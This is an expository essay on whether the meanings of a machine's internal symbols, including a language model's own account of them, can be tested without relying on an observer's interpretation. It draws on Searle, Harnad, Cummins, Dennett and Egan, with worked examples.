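# Whether an AI system's own account of what its symbols mean can be checked without an observer's interpretation

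## What it means to check a machine's meanings without an observer

The states inside a computer are physical, such as voltages on wires or patterns of charge in a memory chip. The people who build and use computers take these states to stand for other things, such as sums of money, words or chess positions. Philosophers of mind disagree over whether the states stand for anything apart from what those people take them to mean. The debate in its present form dates from about 1980 and developed around programs that answered questions about short stories. Large language models, the systems behind present-day chatbots, add a new aspect to the debate because they can produce sentences about their own workings, including what their internal states represent.

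An AI system's account of what its states mean raises a question of fact, which is whether the states have that meaning themselves or only because a reader assigns it to them. It also raises a question of method, which is whether anyone can test the account without first deciding, as an outside observer, what the states mean.

### Tokens, contents and interpretations

A filing cabinet contains information but understands nothing, as Sloman remarks in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, his 1985 defence of the idea that computers can understand some of their own symbols. Suppose a doctor's surgery keeps its patients' folders in one, and the staff put a red plastic tab on the folder of each patient who is allergic to penicillin. The tab is a token, which is a particular physical state or symbol inside a system, considered apart from what it means. Its content is what it is about, here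 one patient's allergy. An interpretation is a mapping from a system's tokens to contents, here from red tabs to penicillin allergies. An attribution is the act of assigning a content to a token, as when a receptionist takes the tab on Mrs Jones's folder to mean that she is allergic. Nothing in the plastic itself favours this interpretation, and another surgery could use the same tabs for unpaid bills.

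Being more active than a cabinet is not enough to make a computer understand its symbols. Sloman points out that copiers and card-sorting machines are active too, and they understand nothing. It matters more that a computer combines and rearranges its tokens by rule. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) defines a symbol system as one that manipulates tokens, such as scratches on paper, holes in a tape or events in a digital computer, by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shape. He adds that the system as a whole must be systematically interpretable.

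Haugeland's *Semantic Engines* (1981) describes the tokens of a formal system both syntactically, as meaningless counters moved like pieces in a board game, and semantically, as symbols that have meanings and can be true or false once somebody has interpreted them. If the rules are well chosen, manipulating the tokens by syntax alone gives results that are correct under the interpretation. This is why a calculator that only manipulates tokens by shape gives correct sums to anyone who reads the display in the usual way. Robert Cummins built his account of computation and cognition on mappings of this kind. Haugeland insists that formal tokens alone give no reason to prefer one interpretation over another. Whatever makes one interpretation right must lie in how the system relates to the world.

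Engineers use "token" more narrowly, for a word or piece of a word that a language model takes in and turns into a vector, a long list of numbers. In the wider philosophical sense, the vector is also a token, as is any other internal state to which someone might assign content.

### Borrowed and original meaning

Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality", a technical term with no special connection to acting on purpose. A belief about Paris has it, and so does a road sign that points to Paris, though the sign has it only because people put it up and read it. Haugeland gives smoke signals and writing as examples of this borrowed, or derived, intentionality. Original intentionality is the aboutness that a state has in its own right. Moisl's *Original intentionality and linguistic meaning* illustrates the derived sort with a thermostat. People routinely say that it "wants" to keep a room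 at an even temperature, though they have good reason to believe that it wants nothing.

The red tab in the surgery plainly has derived intentionality, but some meaning must be original. Sloman notes that if a symbol got its meaning only by translation into further symbols, the translation would never end. Most writers think it ends in human thoughts, and the dispute is over whether it could also end in something inside a computer. Haugeland found it hard to see how one could deny original intentionality to a machine that always acted intelligently. A book does not act on the opinions written in it, which is one reason people credit them to the author. It would be harder to credit a robot's opinions to someone else if the robot acted on them, defended them and changed them in response to counter-evidence.

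John Searle, a persistent critic of the idea that computers have minds, draws a related distinction across all of nature between intrinsic and observer-relative features. A thing has its intrinsic features whatever anyone thinks of it. Searle's examples in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* include mass, gravity, photosynthesis and the pumping of blood by the heart. Observer-relative features depend on somebody using or regarding the thing in a certain way. A rock may be shaped like a chair, for example, but it functions as a chair only relative to people who sit on it or see it as a seat. Original intentionality would be an intrinsic feature of a system, while derived intentionality is observer-relative.

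Searle holds that computation itself is observer-relative. A home computer contains no zeros and ones, he observes, only physical states that somebody can treat as zeros and ones. If he is right, even whether a voltage counts as a symbol depends on an observer, before any question about what it means. He accepts that an investigator could find in a brain a pattern of events with the same structure as a running text editor, and that the pattern would be there regardless of what anyone said about it. But he argues that the investigator could not discover that the pattern is a computation, because that requires an agent who assigns it the role. His concession matters for testing because experiments can identify patterns and causes even if he is right about everything else.

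A meaning can be observer-relative without being arbitrary. If a receptionist took the red tab to mean that the patient prefers morning appointments, she would be wrong by the standard of the practice where she works, and she could find that out.

### Two classic reasons for doubt

The best-known argument against crediting machines with meanings of their own is the Chinese room. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that could answer questions about a story even when the story didn't state the answer. If a man in a story was served a burned hamburger and stormed out without paying, such a program could infer that he did not eat it. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing the program's work by hand. He knows no Chinese and sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the batches by the shapes of their characters.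 Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the characters he hands back answers. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands none of the Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding, and that any intentionality computers appear to have lies in the minds of the people who program them and interpret their output. Critics have replied that the whole room, or a robot built around it, might understand Chinese even if the man does not.

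Harnad calls his version of the difficulty the symbol grounding problem, and illustrates it with a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from it goes from one string of unknown characters to the next and never finds out what any of them means. An adult might still make headway, as cryptologists do with ancient languages, by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. So Harnad adds a harder case, in which the learner has no first language, and he thinks this task is impossible. He considers it closer to the position of a machine that has only symbols. People can interpret the symbols, but their interpretation depends on meanings in their own heads, as it does when they read a book. The problem is how the meaning could become intrinsic to the system. Harnad proposed tying the simplest symbols to detectors that pick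 out categories, such as horses, from sensory input, and building the remaining symbols out of those.

Language models do not work with arbitrary shapes in quite this way. Training adjusts their vectors until words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that models that learn from text alone still face an analogous problem, though they think some models can overcome it. They also separate the dictionary from Searle's Chinese room, which Harnad had presented as an example of his own problem. Searle is concerned with understanding, while Harnad, as they read him, is concerned with whether the symbols inside a system mean anything, whether or not the system understands them. Harnad's question is more useful for checking meanings, because an investigator can ask what a token stands for without first proving that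 a mind grasps it.

Both arguments rest on judgements about imagined cases and offer little to persuade a reader who does not share those judgements. They do make it look unsafe to infer from good output that a machine has meanings of its own, because the output would be the same if the audience supplied all the meaning.

### Independence of fact and independence of evidence

"Without an observer" covers two different demands. A pond has a temperature even if no one measures it, although someone has to read a thermometer for anyone to learn what it is. Similarly, a meaning has independence of fact if the token would have its content even if no one ever attributed it. Original intentionality, if a machine had any, would be independent in this way.

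A test has independence of evidence if it does not assume the interpretation it is supposed to check. One practical sign of this is that someone who rejected the interpretation, or had never heard of it, could run the test and record the same result. The test can still depend on people to design it and read its outcome, as every experiment does.

A check can avoid assuming the claim it tests even without independence of fact. Suppose the surgery sends all its patients to a laboratory whose staff know nothing about the tabs, then compares the laboratory's list of penicillin allergies with the red-tabbed folders. A close match supports the claim that red tabs mark allergic patients, and nobody had to assume the claim to get the list. But the tabs have that meaning only because the receptionists use them that way.

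The reverse can happen too. A dog may have expectations about its dinner that don't depend on what anyone says about them, even if people describe its behaviour from the outset as expecting, hoping and searching in every experiment they devise. Haugeland presents a similar worry as the behaviourists' complaint against explaining behaviour by thoughts. They argue that one can always invent any number of beliefs and desires to account for whatever an organism does, and that without an independent empirical check on which are right, it seems disreputable to accept any.

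Searle relies on the same division when he answers the other minds reply, which holds that we know other people's minds only through their behaviour, so we ought to grant minds to computers that behave equally well. He answers that the issue is what he attributes to other people when he attributes cognitive states to them, not how he knows they have those states. This is a fair defence of a claim about fact. On evidence, he says only that the cognitive sciences must presuppose that the mental is real and knowable, much as physics does with physical objects. That may be enough for psychology in general, but it doesn't help someone test a particular claim about a particular token.

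Circular tests are easy to build by accident. Someone might try to confirm that the figure 7 on a calculator's display means the number seven by pressing 3, + and 4. The display shows 7, but this confirms the reading only for someone who already takes the keys to mean three, plus and four, and so applies to the keys the same interpretation they are testing on the display. The test can detect a faulty calculator, and it shows that the usual reading is consistent across the keys and the display, but it leaves open whether the machine's states are about numbers at all.

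### Who assigns the contents

Different parties assign meanings to a machine's tokens. Designers and users assign many of them. Sloman mentions the manual in which engineers specify that 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false". An outside researcher may also work out a mapping by studying the system. For example, the researcher may find that one internal state of a language model becomes active whenever the text concerns Paris, and label it the Paris state. The system may also assign meanings itself. These assignments can be built in, or the system can learn them, as when one of Harnad's detectors comes to fix what the name "horse" applies to. A language model can also state its assignments in words.

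Sloman's case for built-in meanings starts from the memory address, a pattern of bits that directs a computer to one storage location. He proposes that in a simple machine, a symbol refers to an object when it makes the machine's activities relate to or involve that object. An address easily meets this condition, because the circuits go only to that location, whatever people take the bits to mean. Sloman infers that the machine itself attaches a primitive meaning to the symbol, however anyone reads it. Searle could accept every causal fact in this description and still deny that it amounts to reference. The evidence still doesn't depend on an observer's interpretation, since anyone can alter what the location holds and see whether the machine's behaviour changes. But reference to things outside the machine is harder, as Sloman grants, and causal links with the world reduce a symbol's ambiguity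 but never fully remove it.

When a model explains in English what one of its states represents, the explanation is much less like a memory address than it seems. It consists of more tokens, which also need interpretation, so it risks becoming one more entry in Harnad's dictionary. An investigator can read the words as ordinary English, but that check depends on the meanings English speakers have given them. The investigator can also compare the explanation with a researcher's label for the same state. That check depends on the researcher, and a match might show only that the model and the researcher learned their habits of description from the same body of human writing.

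Searle settles whether there is understanding in the Chinese room by taking the word of the man inside, who reports that the characters are squiggles to him. Readers accept his report because they already assume that his English means what it appears to mean. With a machine, that assumption is in dispute. The question is therefore whether anyone can check a system's own account of what its symbols mean without relying on the meanings assigned by its designers, its users or the researchers who study it.

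## How an interpretation turns a computation into addition or reasoning

People press the buttons of an adding machine and its display changes. The buttons and display are physical and numbers are not, yet it seems plainly true that the machine adds. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, starts from this puzzle to work out how a physical system could represent anything, then applies the answer to thinking.

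He asks only what representation must be if the computational theory of cognition, the view that minds work by manipulating symbols according to rules, is to be true and to explain anything. He treats what gives beliefs and desires their contents as a separate question. On his view, a calculator represents numbers but has no beliefs. The account, which he sets out in the chapter *Interpretational Semantics*, therefore describes a more modest kind of content than original intentionality, one that an investigator can look for in a machine's behavior.

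### Satisfying one function and instantiating another

A mathematical function pairs each input with exactly one output. The plus function, for example, pairs 2 and 3 with 5. An adding machine satisfies a different function, which Cummins calls g. Each input to g is a sequence of five button presses (clear, a first figure, plus, a second figure, equals), and the output is the resulting display. The machine satisfies g because the inputs and outputs of g are literally events and states of the machine. It cannot satisfy plus in this sense, because numbers are not states of a machine. It instantiates plus, which means that it satisfies a function whose inputs and outputs stand for those of plus under an interpretation.

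The exact condition is that there must exist an interpretation I such that

g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

Here x is a sequence of presses, and I(x) is the pair of numbers those presses stand for. The display is y, and I(y) is the number it stands for. Read from left to right, the formula requires that if a display appears, it stands for the correct sum. Read from right to left, it requires that if a display stands for the correct sum, it is the one that appears, so two different displays cannot both stand for five.

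The key presses must also cause the display. Entering any two numbers within the machine's range, even a pair nobody has tried, must normally produce a display that stands for their sum. A broken machine that always displays 7 isn't adding, even though it gives the right answer to 3 + 4.

Cummins compares the arrangement to London's Tower Bridge, where two towers connect a roadway to a walkway high above it. The roadway is g, which leads from presses to a display. The walkway is the plus function, which leads from a pair of numbers to their sum. The towers are the interpretation, which leads up from the presses to the numbers and from the display to the sum. If the machine adds, someone who starts at the presses will reach the same number whether they climb the first tower and cross the walkway or cross the roadway and climb the second tower.

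### Reading a machine with crossed wires

Suppose a simple adding machine has correctly labelled buttons and a window that lights up one figure at a time. During a repair, somebody accidentally swaps the wires to the 5 and the 7. The rest of the machinery is unchanged, but some results now look wrong.

| Sum entered | Display | Usual reading of the display | Meaning in the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
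| 2 + 2 | 4 | four | four |
| 2 + 3 | 7 | seven | five |
| 1 + 4 | 7 | seven | five |
| 3 + 4 | 5 | five | seven |
| 2 + 5 | 5 | five | seven |

On the usual reading, the machine fails the condition. The presses in the second row stand for 2 and 3, which add up to five, but the display stands for seven. An investigator can fix this without rewiring the machine by interpreting the display 7 as five and the display 5 as seven. Every row then satisfies the formula. The investigator can get the new reading of 7 from the trial with 2 + 3 and test it with 1 + 4, which must also display 7 if the reading is right. If a loose connection swapped the wires at random between sums, no reading of the figures would work for long.

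Cummins uses a machine with mislabelled buttons and crossed wires to distinguish two meanings a display can have. The figure 7 means seven by convention, but in this machine it means five. People call a display scrambled when these meanings differ. The two meanings could not differ if a display's meaning in the machine were just its conventional meaning.

Slivovsky (2009) quotes an example from a 1991 paper by Cummins and Georg Schwarz in *Renewing Cognitive Science*, a thesis critical of the computational approach. An archaeological expedition digs up a device with twelve buttons, each marked with a strange symbol, and a window that displays only ten of the symbols. The finder guesses that these ten are digits. After a few test runs, the finder discovers that the displays can be consistently interpreted as products of the numbers entered, so the device is a multiplier.

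The decoding is easier than it sounds once the finder suspects multiplication in base ten. One symbol is the result whenever it is entered with any other, so it must be 0. Another always returns the symbol entered with it, so it must be 1. Of the remaining eight digits, only 2 has a one-digit square and cube, which are 4 and 8. Of the five then left, only 3 has a one-digit square, which is 9, and 2 × 3 gives 6. The finder can tell the last two digits, 5 and 7, apart by multiplying each by 2, since 5 gives the known symbols for 1 and 0, and 7 gives those for 1 and 4. The guess could easily have failed, because most ways of wiring twelve buttons to a window would not fit multiplication.

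This improves on the circular test with 3 + 4 on a calculator. Someone who thought the digits were decorations could still make a full record of which key presses lead to which displays. It is then a mathematical question whether any mapping turns that whole record into addition. But the investigator still has to think of trying addition, and other mappings may fit the same record.

Cummins holds that the displays represent numbers in the machine as long as a suitable interpretation exists, even if nobody has found it. He does ask that the interpretation be "direct", roughly that the machine and not the mapping should do the computing, though he admits he cannot define this. In one sense, the machine adds because it represents numbers, but Cummins accepts that his view makes the reverse the more important truth, that it represents numbers because it adds.

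### What happens between the buttons and the display

The formula relates presses to displays but doesn't specify what happens in between. Many things satisfy a function without computing it. Cummins gives the examples of mousetraps, which snap when tripped, and planets, which follow their orbits without calculating them. Computing a function means executing a program for it, which he compares to following a recipe. A recipe for hollandaise sauce divides the task into steps, such as adding three eggs to a bowl, that a cook can do without knowing how to make the sauce. In a machine, each step is a small function that the machine satisfies without computing it. The steps happen in the right order because the result of each one triggers the next.

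Slivovsky objects that computation then ultimately consists of satisfaction, and that the definition is too loose to distinguish computers from other things without a reasonably precise account of what an algorithm is. He has a point. An apple that falls for t seconds satisfies a simple equation for distance, and nobody thinks it calculates. But one could divide the fall into one-second steps, each starting from the position and speed at the end of the last, and call that a program.

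Even without a perfect definition, an investigator can often find out which of two programs a machine is running. In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, a later paper on explanation in psychology, Cummins describes two machines that both multiply correctly. One uses the method of partial products taught in school, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. The repeated adder takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12. The school-method machine takes about the same time for both, because its time depends on how many digits the multiplier has. An investigator can therefore tell the machines apart by timing them. Timing can mislead, because someone could build a machine that works out how long a repeated adder would take and delays its answers to match. Disabling the part that does the timing might reveal this.

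The two machines also differ in what their internal states could represent. When the repeated adder multiplies 4 by 3, one of its states should stand for 4, then 8, then 12. The school-method machine may contain nothing that ever stands for 8. An interpretation therefore has to fit the intermediate steps as well as the input and output. This rules out many interpretations, though in Cummins's view not all the alternatives. A researcher's claim that a certain state holds the running total could be false even if every answer the machine gives is right.

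### Representation as simulation

Cummins calls this kind of representation s-representation, where the s stands for simulation. One process s-represents another simply by simulating it under an interpretation. The adding machine s-represents sums because its displays track them. An interpretation is proper if the tokens really do track what it takes them to represent.

The idea comes from mathematical science. Galileo used geometrical figures to represent times and distances, and a parabola represents the path of a projectile. Scientists routinely distinguish what a model represents from what its maker hoped it would represent. Cummins observes that nobody would think a linear equation represents the relation between time and distance in free fall just because someone intended it to.

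Since models can fit well or badly, s-representation comes in degrees. A faulty adding machine that never carries gives 25 for 12 + 13, which is right, but 22 for 17 + 15, which should be 32. Of the hundred possible pairs of units digits, 55 add up to nine or less and need no carrying. If the tens don't need carrying either, the machine is right slightly more than half the time. On Cummins's account, it simulates addition imperfectly and misrepresents some of the sums. A machine that got nearly every sum wrong would not represent sums at all, but there is no sharp line between misrepresenting sums and failing to represent them.

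S-representation is also relative to a target, which is the function or process that the machine simulates. The machine that doesn't carry simulates addition poorly, but it perfectly simulates a different function, which adds each column separately and keeps only the last digit of each sum. For that function, 22 is the right answer to 17 and 15. Cummins supposes that there is always some other function that an imperfect machine simulates better, and he concludes that it makes no sense to ask what a machine s-represents without specifying the function.

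This doesn't trouble him, because his purpose is explanation. To explain how a machine adds, he needs it to simulate addition, and it doesn't matter if it simulates other things as well. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know whether a machine has made a mistake. The 22 is an error if the target is addition, but the simulation itself doesn't establish that the target is addition.

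Programmers often find that a representation they intended has failed. Suppose someone writing a program to play bridge says that a certain data structure, an organised block of symbols in the program's memory, represents the opponent's hand. If the program plays hopelessly, Cummins thinks the programmer should say only that she meant it to represent the hand. The fault may be in the procedures that use the data structure, and by correcting them she could make the representation succeed without changing any symbols in the structure. What a token s-represents therefore depends on what the rest of the system does with it.

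This is easy to overlook when labels resemble English. "K-clubs" means the king of clubs to a person reading the program, but it represents that card in the program only if the program handles it accordingly. Cummins therefore distinguishes what a programmer intends a symbol to represent, what it represents in the system, and what it means in an outside language such as English. The same caution applies to a language model's English descriptions of its own states.

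### From adding to inferring

The computational theory explains thought in the same way as addition, but the function at the top of the bridge has to be something other than arithmetic. Cummins describes the theory's idea of cognition as rationalist. On this view, a system thinks about a subject, rather than merely reacting to its surroundings, if its behaviour is rational given its inputs and internal states. Standards of rationality apply to things that can be true or false, so the function at the top must relate propositions as premises to conclusions.

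Cummins calls a cognitive system an inference engine, meaning "a system that merits an inferential characterization". Such a characterization describes what the system does as drawing conclusions from premises. On the computational theory, the system merits this description because it takes tokens that represent premises and computes tokens that represent the corresponding conclusions.

A doctor's surgery might have a simple machine of this kind, which stores strings of characters and follows one rule. Whenever its memory contains both a string of the form X > Y and X on its own, it writes Y. Suppose it holds the first two strings in this table and writes the third.

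| Token | Content under the interpretation |
|---|---|
| A > B | If Mrs Jones is allergic to penicillin, she must not have amoxicillin. |
| A | Mrs Jones is allergic to penicillin. |
| B | She must not have amoxicillin. |

The rule depends only on the shapes of the strings. But if we interpret > as "if … then", the third line follows from the other two, whatever propositions A and B stand for. The computation goes from a pair of strings to a third string, and the interpretation links it to an inference from two premises to their conclusion.

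An investigator can misread a sign here, much as the display was misread. Suppose another machine writes A whenever it holds A > B and B. Under the interpretation in the table, it infers that Mrs Jones is allergic from the fact that she must not have amoxicillin. This is a fallacy, because she might have to avoid the drug for some other reason. But if > means "if", so that A > B means "A if B", the same step is valid. As with the crossed wires, the investigator learns which reading fits from what the machine does, whatever the designer meant by the sign.

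The criterion is older than the bridge picture. Cummins traces it to his book *The Nature of Psychological Explanation* (1983), which has a major section called "Understanding Cognitive Capacities", and he finds the same conception in work by Haugeland and Daniel Dennett. Campbell's thesis, *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind* (1990), which draws heavily on the 1983 book, distinguishes descriptive from interpretive explanations of what a machine can do. His example is a device that takes in one punched card and puts out another. A descriptive explanation refers to the patterns of holes and the parts that carry a current when two gates are closed. In an interpretive explanation, someone reads the first card as a request for the sum of four and four and the second as the answer, eight, and may then describe the parts inside as making small inferences.

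Campbell points out that interpretation cannot explain every level of a computation, because numbers have no causal powers. At some point the explanation reaches capacities so simple that they can only be explained physically. The advantage of interpretation is that one explanation can cover different machines. A Macintosh and an IBM computer could both play chess with the program Sargon III, though their circuits were different. An explanation that mentions ranking positions and sorting through variations could be the same for both, while each would need its own purely physical explanation.

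He also complains that such accounts don't explain what it is to interpret a capacity as one thing or another. Cummins's formula largely explains this for addition, but it helps with reasoning only if someone can say what the machine's steps are supposed to match. Whether a machine that merits being described as reasoning really reasons is a further question.

### The specification problem

A machine counts as reasoning only by some standard. Arithmetic provides the standard for an adding machine, and logic provides it for the machine in the surgery. In both cases, people can state the right answer without mentioning a machine. Cummins needs this to be possible for thought in general, because nobody can ask whether a machine supports the upper span of the bridge until they know what that span is. He calls the difficulty of stating this the specification problem, and he had come to think it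 was the hardest part of the programme.

He suspected that much of everyday intelligence has no such specification. Reasoning about falling bodies can be judged by whether its predictions follow from the laws of mechanics, but there are no special laws of clothing. Clothes obey the laws of physics, and people have rules about what to iron and how to dress for different occasions, but he doubted that anyone could turn those rules into a program with a person's sense of what to wear. He suggested that people who are good at such things may rely on examples instead of rules, and thought that recognizing faces and finding the way home might be similar.

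Recognizing faces is a less clear case than choosing clothes, where people may be unable to agree even on which answers are correct. When a receptionist identifies a visitor as Mrs Jones, she is either right or wrong, and we can check by looking at the visitor's identity card. But the receptionist could not list premises from which it follows that this is Mrs Jones, and no law connects the shape of a nose with a name. An engineer can therefore measure how accurate a face-recognition system is even if nobody can say what would count as good reasoning from the picture to the name.

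In his later paper, Cummins raises the same problem for chess, a game with completely explicit rules. Intelligent players make different moves in the same position, and a single player may choose differently on different occasions. So no single function from positions to moves amounts to playing intelligent chess, although a great many would do. Cummins concludes that, in practice, the only way to specify one of them is to write a program that computes it. But a program cannot serve as an independent check on itself. A looser standard would help, such as accepting any move that doesn't throw away a winning position. Chess allows such a standard because players agree on what winning is, but there is no comparable agreement about what makes a good reply in a conversation.

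Engineers sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a result they can measure. Slivovsky repeats a textbook warning that a clever cleaning robot, scored on how much dirt it picks up, might bring in a load of dirt every morning to clean it up again. He argues that for tasks such as automatic translation, nobody can describe in reasonable detail what a system has to do without relying on the notion of intelligence. He admits that he has no conclusive argument, and part of his evidence was that every attempt at these tasks had so far failed, which is out of date now that language models translate well. But the models learned from examples, without anyone first writing down what makes a translation correct, so their success does not supply the missing specification.

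If the specification problem has no solution, Cummins expects people to fall back on defining cognition as whatever humans do when they solve problems or find their way home. A machine would then count as cognitive if it were indistinguishable from a human in the relevant respects, a conception he credits to Alan Turing.

Training examples create a similar dependence on people. Cummins notes that a programmer can train a neural network, a web of simple connected units, to do something the programmer has no idea how to do. The training requires inputs paired with correct responses, and somebody has to choose both. A network trained on photographs of outfits, each scored by a panel of judges, might come to predict the panel's scores very closely. But an investigator who wanted to check whether its high scores stood for well-chosen clothes could compare them only with the opinions of people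 like those judges.

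## Whether a system that can be interpreted as reasoning really reasons

The surgery's rule-following machine holds the strings A > B and A, and it writes B. Under the staff's interpretation, it has concluded that Mrs Jones must not have amoxicillin. Suppose the practice closes and everyone who knew what the strings stood for moves away, but the machine keeps running and still writes B whenever its rule applies. Cummins requires only that a suitable interpretation exist, so by his criterion the machine still draws the same inference. Many people would hesitate to say that a machine running in an empty building has reached a conclusion about Mrs Jones.

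Interpreted cognition is a process that someone can describe as reasoning after interpreting its tokens. Genuine cognition is reasoning whose contents belong to the system whether or not anyone interprets it. The machine's work on Saturday still qualifies as interpreted cognition. This is a fact about the machine, since one that wrote random strings would not qualify. Philosophers disagree about whether genuine cognition requires anything more, and if so, what.

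### Representation without thought

Cummins grants that representation in computers is somehow connected to the contents of thoughts, but he says that the meaning a computational theory needs is no more the content of a thought than entropy is history. One way to connect the two is to say that thoughts contain representations. Believing that Mrs Jones is allergic would then be, roughly, having a representation with that content that functions as a belief, and the belief would get its content from the representation. Cummins calls this the representational theory of intentionality and considers it extremely problematic for anyone who accepts his account of representation.

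Beliefs also seem to depend on things that make no difference to a computation. Two identical machines, one in Leeds and one in Cardiff, might each be in a surgery with a patient called Mrs Jones. They go through the same steps, but anyone who credited them with beliefs would say the beliefs were about different women. Philosophers usually make the point with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet almost exactly like this one, where everyone has a duplicate. Cummins agrees that he and his duplicate would have different beliefs even though their computations were the same. He thinks a computational theory can set this difference aside, because it tries to explain capacities that a system could keep in a very different environment.

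Cummins describes the basic assumption of the computational theory as the claim that symbol manipulation, under a proper interpretation, is cognition. He uses "cognition" for whatever merits a description in terms of premises and conclusions, so the surgery machine can be cognitive in his sense without having beliefs about anyone. His claim therefore doesn't answer the question about the empty building.

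He does think that a proper interpretation reveals something. He compares it to a pair of imaginary "Newton glasses". Someone who looks at a pool table through them sees only arrows on a flat surface. Each arrow starts at a ball's centre of gravity, and its length and direction represent the ball's momentum. The colours disappear, leaving a system that conserves momentum and energy. He thinks the right interpretation of a machine should likewise filter out everything but the reasoning. The comparison supports him less than it seems to, though, because the two sides disagree about whether contents have to mean something to the system that reasons with them, and nobody thinks that momentum has to mean anything to the balls.

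### Whether a good fit leaves anything out

If readers accept Searle's judgement about the Chinese room, the room is a direct counterexample to the inferential criterion. Under the ordinary interpretation of Chinese, the man's shuffling of symbols leads from the premises that the hamburger was burned and the customer left angrily to the conclusion that the customer did not eat. The rule book ensures that many other conclusions follow in the same way, so the process deserves to be described as inference at least as much as the surgery machine's does. Yet the man has no idea that a hamburger is involved, and for Searle a better interpretation would not help, because the man would not have that interpretation either. Those who credit the whole room with understanding can answer that the inferential description applies to the whole process, in which the man does the clerical work, and not to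 the man himself.

Haugeland gives a reason to be careful about requiring someone inside a system who understands its symbols. That inner figure, which philosophers call a homunculus (Latin for "little person"), would have to think too, and its thinking would need its own explanation. People may suppose that a homunculus reads and directs their thoughts because following the rules of reason is hard, unlike the way stones follow the laws of physics, and because applying those rules correctly depends on what the thoughts mean. But people can explain a chess program's moves by citing the rules of the game and some rules of thumb for choosing plausible moves, without imagining a small player inside who understands them. This removes one bad argument for an inner reader, though Searle never asked for a homunculus, and it does not show that the program's symbols mean anything to the program.

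Haugeland adds that on any occasion there seems to be a definite right answer about which reasoning the machine used. Suppose a chess program declines to give up its queen for a pawn. It may have looked several moves ahead and found that it would lose, or applied a rule of thumb against trading queens for pawns. An investigator can set up a position in which giving up the queen wins two moves later. A program that looks ahead should find the sacrifice, and one that relies on the rule will miss it. If the result is still unclear, the investigator can read the program. The behaviourists' complaint that one can always invent some set of beliefs to fit what an organism does is much weaker when applied to a system whose inner workings people can inspect.

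Chess, however, is an unusually favourable case. Any object can serve as a queen if the players move it as the rules require, and Haugeland calls such games self-contained because nothing outside them affects which moves are legal. A chess program's symbol for its queen therefore doesn't have to refer to anything outside the game. The surgery machine's symbols would have to refer to amoxicillin and Mrs Jones, but the machine could run for years without any of its steps depending on either. When Haugeland suggests that a machine's meanings might be original, he has in mind a system that makes sense as a whole and acts on its opinions, which takes much more than writing B.

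The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further and denies that belief requires more than a good fit. *Some Thoughts on Dennett*, a set of lecture notes, calls him an interpretationist, someone who thinks representational states are attributions people make to explain complex systems. A person can explain an event by the physical states involved (the physical stance) or by what the system was designed to do (the design stance). A person taking the intentional stance attributes to the system the beliefs and desires it ought to have and expects it to act on them. Someone playing against a chess program might assume that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its rook.

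The computer scientist John McCarthy quotes the boldest version of this view in his notes, *Dennett's "The intentional stance"* (1990). According to Dennett, a true believer is any system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted from the intentional stance. The system believes that Mrs Jones is allergic if the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief, and there is no further fact about whether the belief is genuine. Cummins doesn't accept this as an account of representation, because it ties representation to rational belief, which a calculator lacks.

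McCarthy's own reservation was that people usually want more than predictability. They want to be able to say, for example, that nothing anyone tells a certain man will convince him that 2 + 2 = 5. This claim covers every argument somebody might try, including those nobody ever will. Dennett could treat it as a very large collection of predictions. But then the best interpretation of a system depends partly on what it would do in situations that never arise, and two systems with identical records so far might behave differently in those situations. An investigator who has only the record does not yet know which interpretation predicts best.

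### What the theorist adds

An engineer who knows the shapes of the surgery machine's strings can predict everything it will write without knowing what any of them means. The philosopher Stephen Stich turned this into a challenge to computational theories in general by asking why the strings should be called representations at all if only their shapes have effects. Cummins thinks the answer depends on what one wants to explain. The shapes are enough to explain why the machine writes B, but someone explaining how it reaches a correct conclusion about a drug has to refer to what the strings mean, since a string without a meaning is neither correct nor incorrect.

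The linguist Noam Chomsky would leave contents out of the science. As Egan presents his position in *How to Think about Mental Content*, a frog's "representation of a fly" is just a convenient label for an internal state with a certain role in the frog's processing. Chomsky thinks it is meaningless to ask whether the state is about a fly or a moving dot. In terms of Cummins's bridge, he removes the upper span and keeps the roadway. Egan objects that intelligent systems have many kinds of states between input and output, and surely not all of them are representations.

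Egan's own proposal divides content into two kinds, mathematical and cognitive. One of her examples is a filter in David Marr's theory of early vision that takes the light intensity at each point of the retinal image and calculates how it changes across the image. Suppose six neighbouring points have intensities of 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50. If we leave out a step that smooths the image, the changes from one point to the next are 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0, and the changes in those changes are 0, 40, −40 and 0. The switch from plus to minus marks where dark gives way to light. In ordinary surroundings this is often the edge of an object, so people say the filter helps to detect edges. But Marr treated the mathematical description as the one that matters, and Egan points out that the filter would compute the same function in a world where light behaved very differently.

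Egan's other example is Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of reaching, which holds that the brain works out the position of the hand from the angles of the joints, subtracts it from the position of the target, and converts the difference into changes in the joint angles. If the hand is at (10, 20) and a cup is at (25, 30), measured in centimetres across and ahead, the difference is (15, 10), so the hand must move 15 centimetres to the right and 10 forward. A mariner who knew the positions of the ship and a buried treasure relative to the home port could use the same subtraction to find the treasure, so the subtraction itself is not about hands or treasure.

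Egan holds that cognitive contents such as edges and cups belong to a gloss, which the theorist adds to the mathematics to connect it with the ability being explained. Researchers assume that people succeed in seeing and grasping things, and they want to know how. If she is right, an investigator can correctly identify the function a machine computes and still have chosen its everyday contents to suit an explanation. The mathematical contents also need interpretation, although they look firmer because they stay the same when the surroundings change. Neurons don't contain vectors, just as an adding machine doesn't contain numbers, and Egan herself remarks that mappings between physical states and mathematical objects are easy to find.

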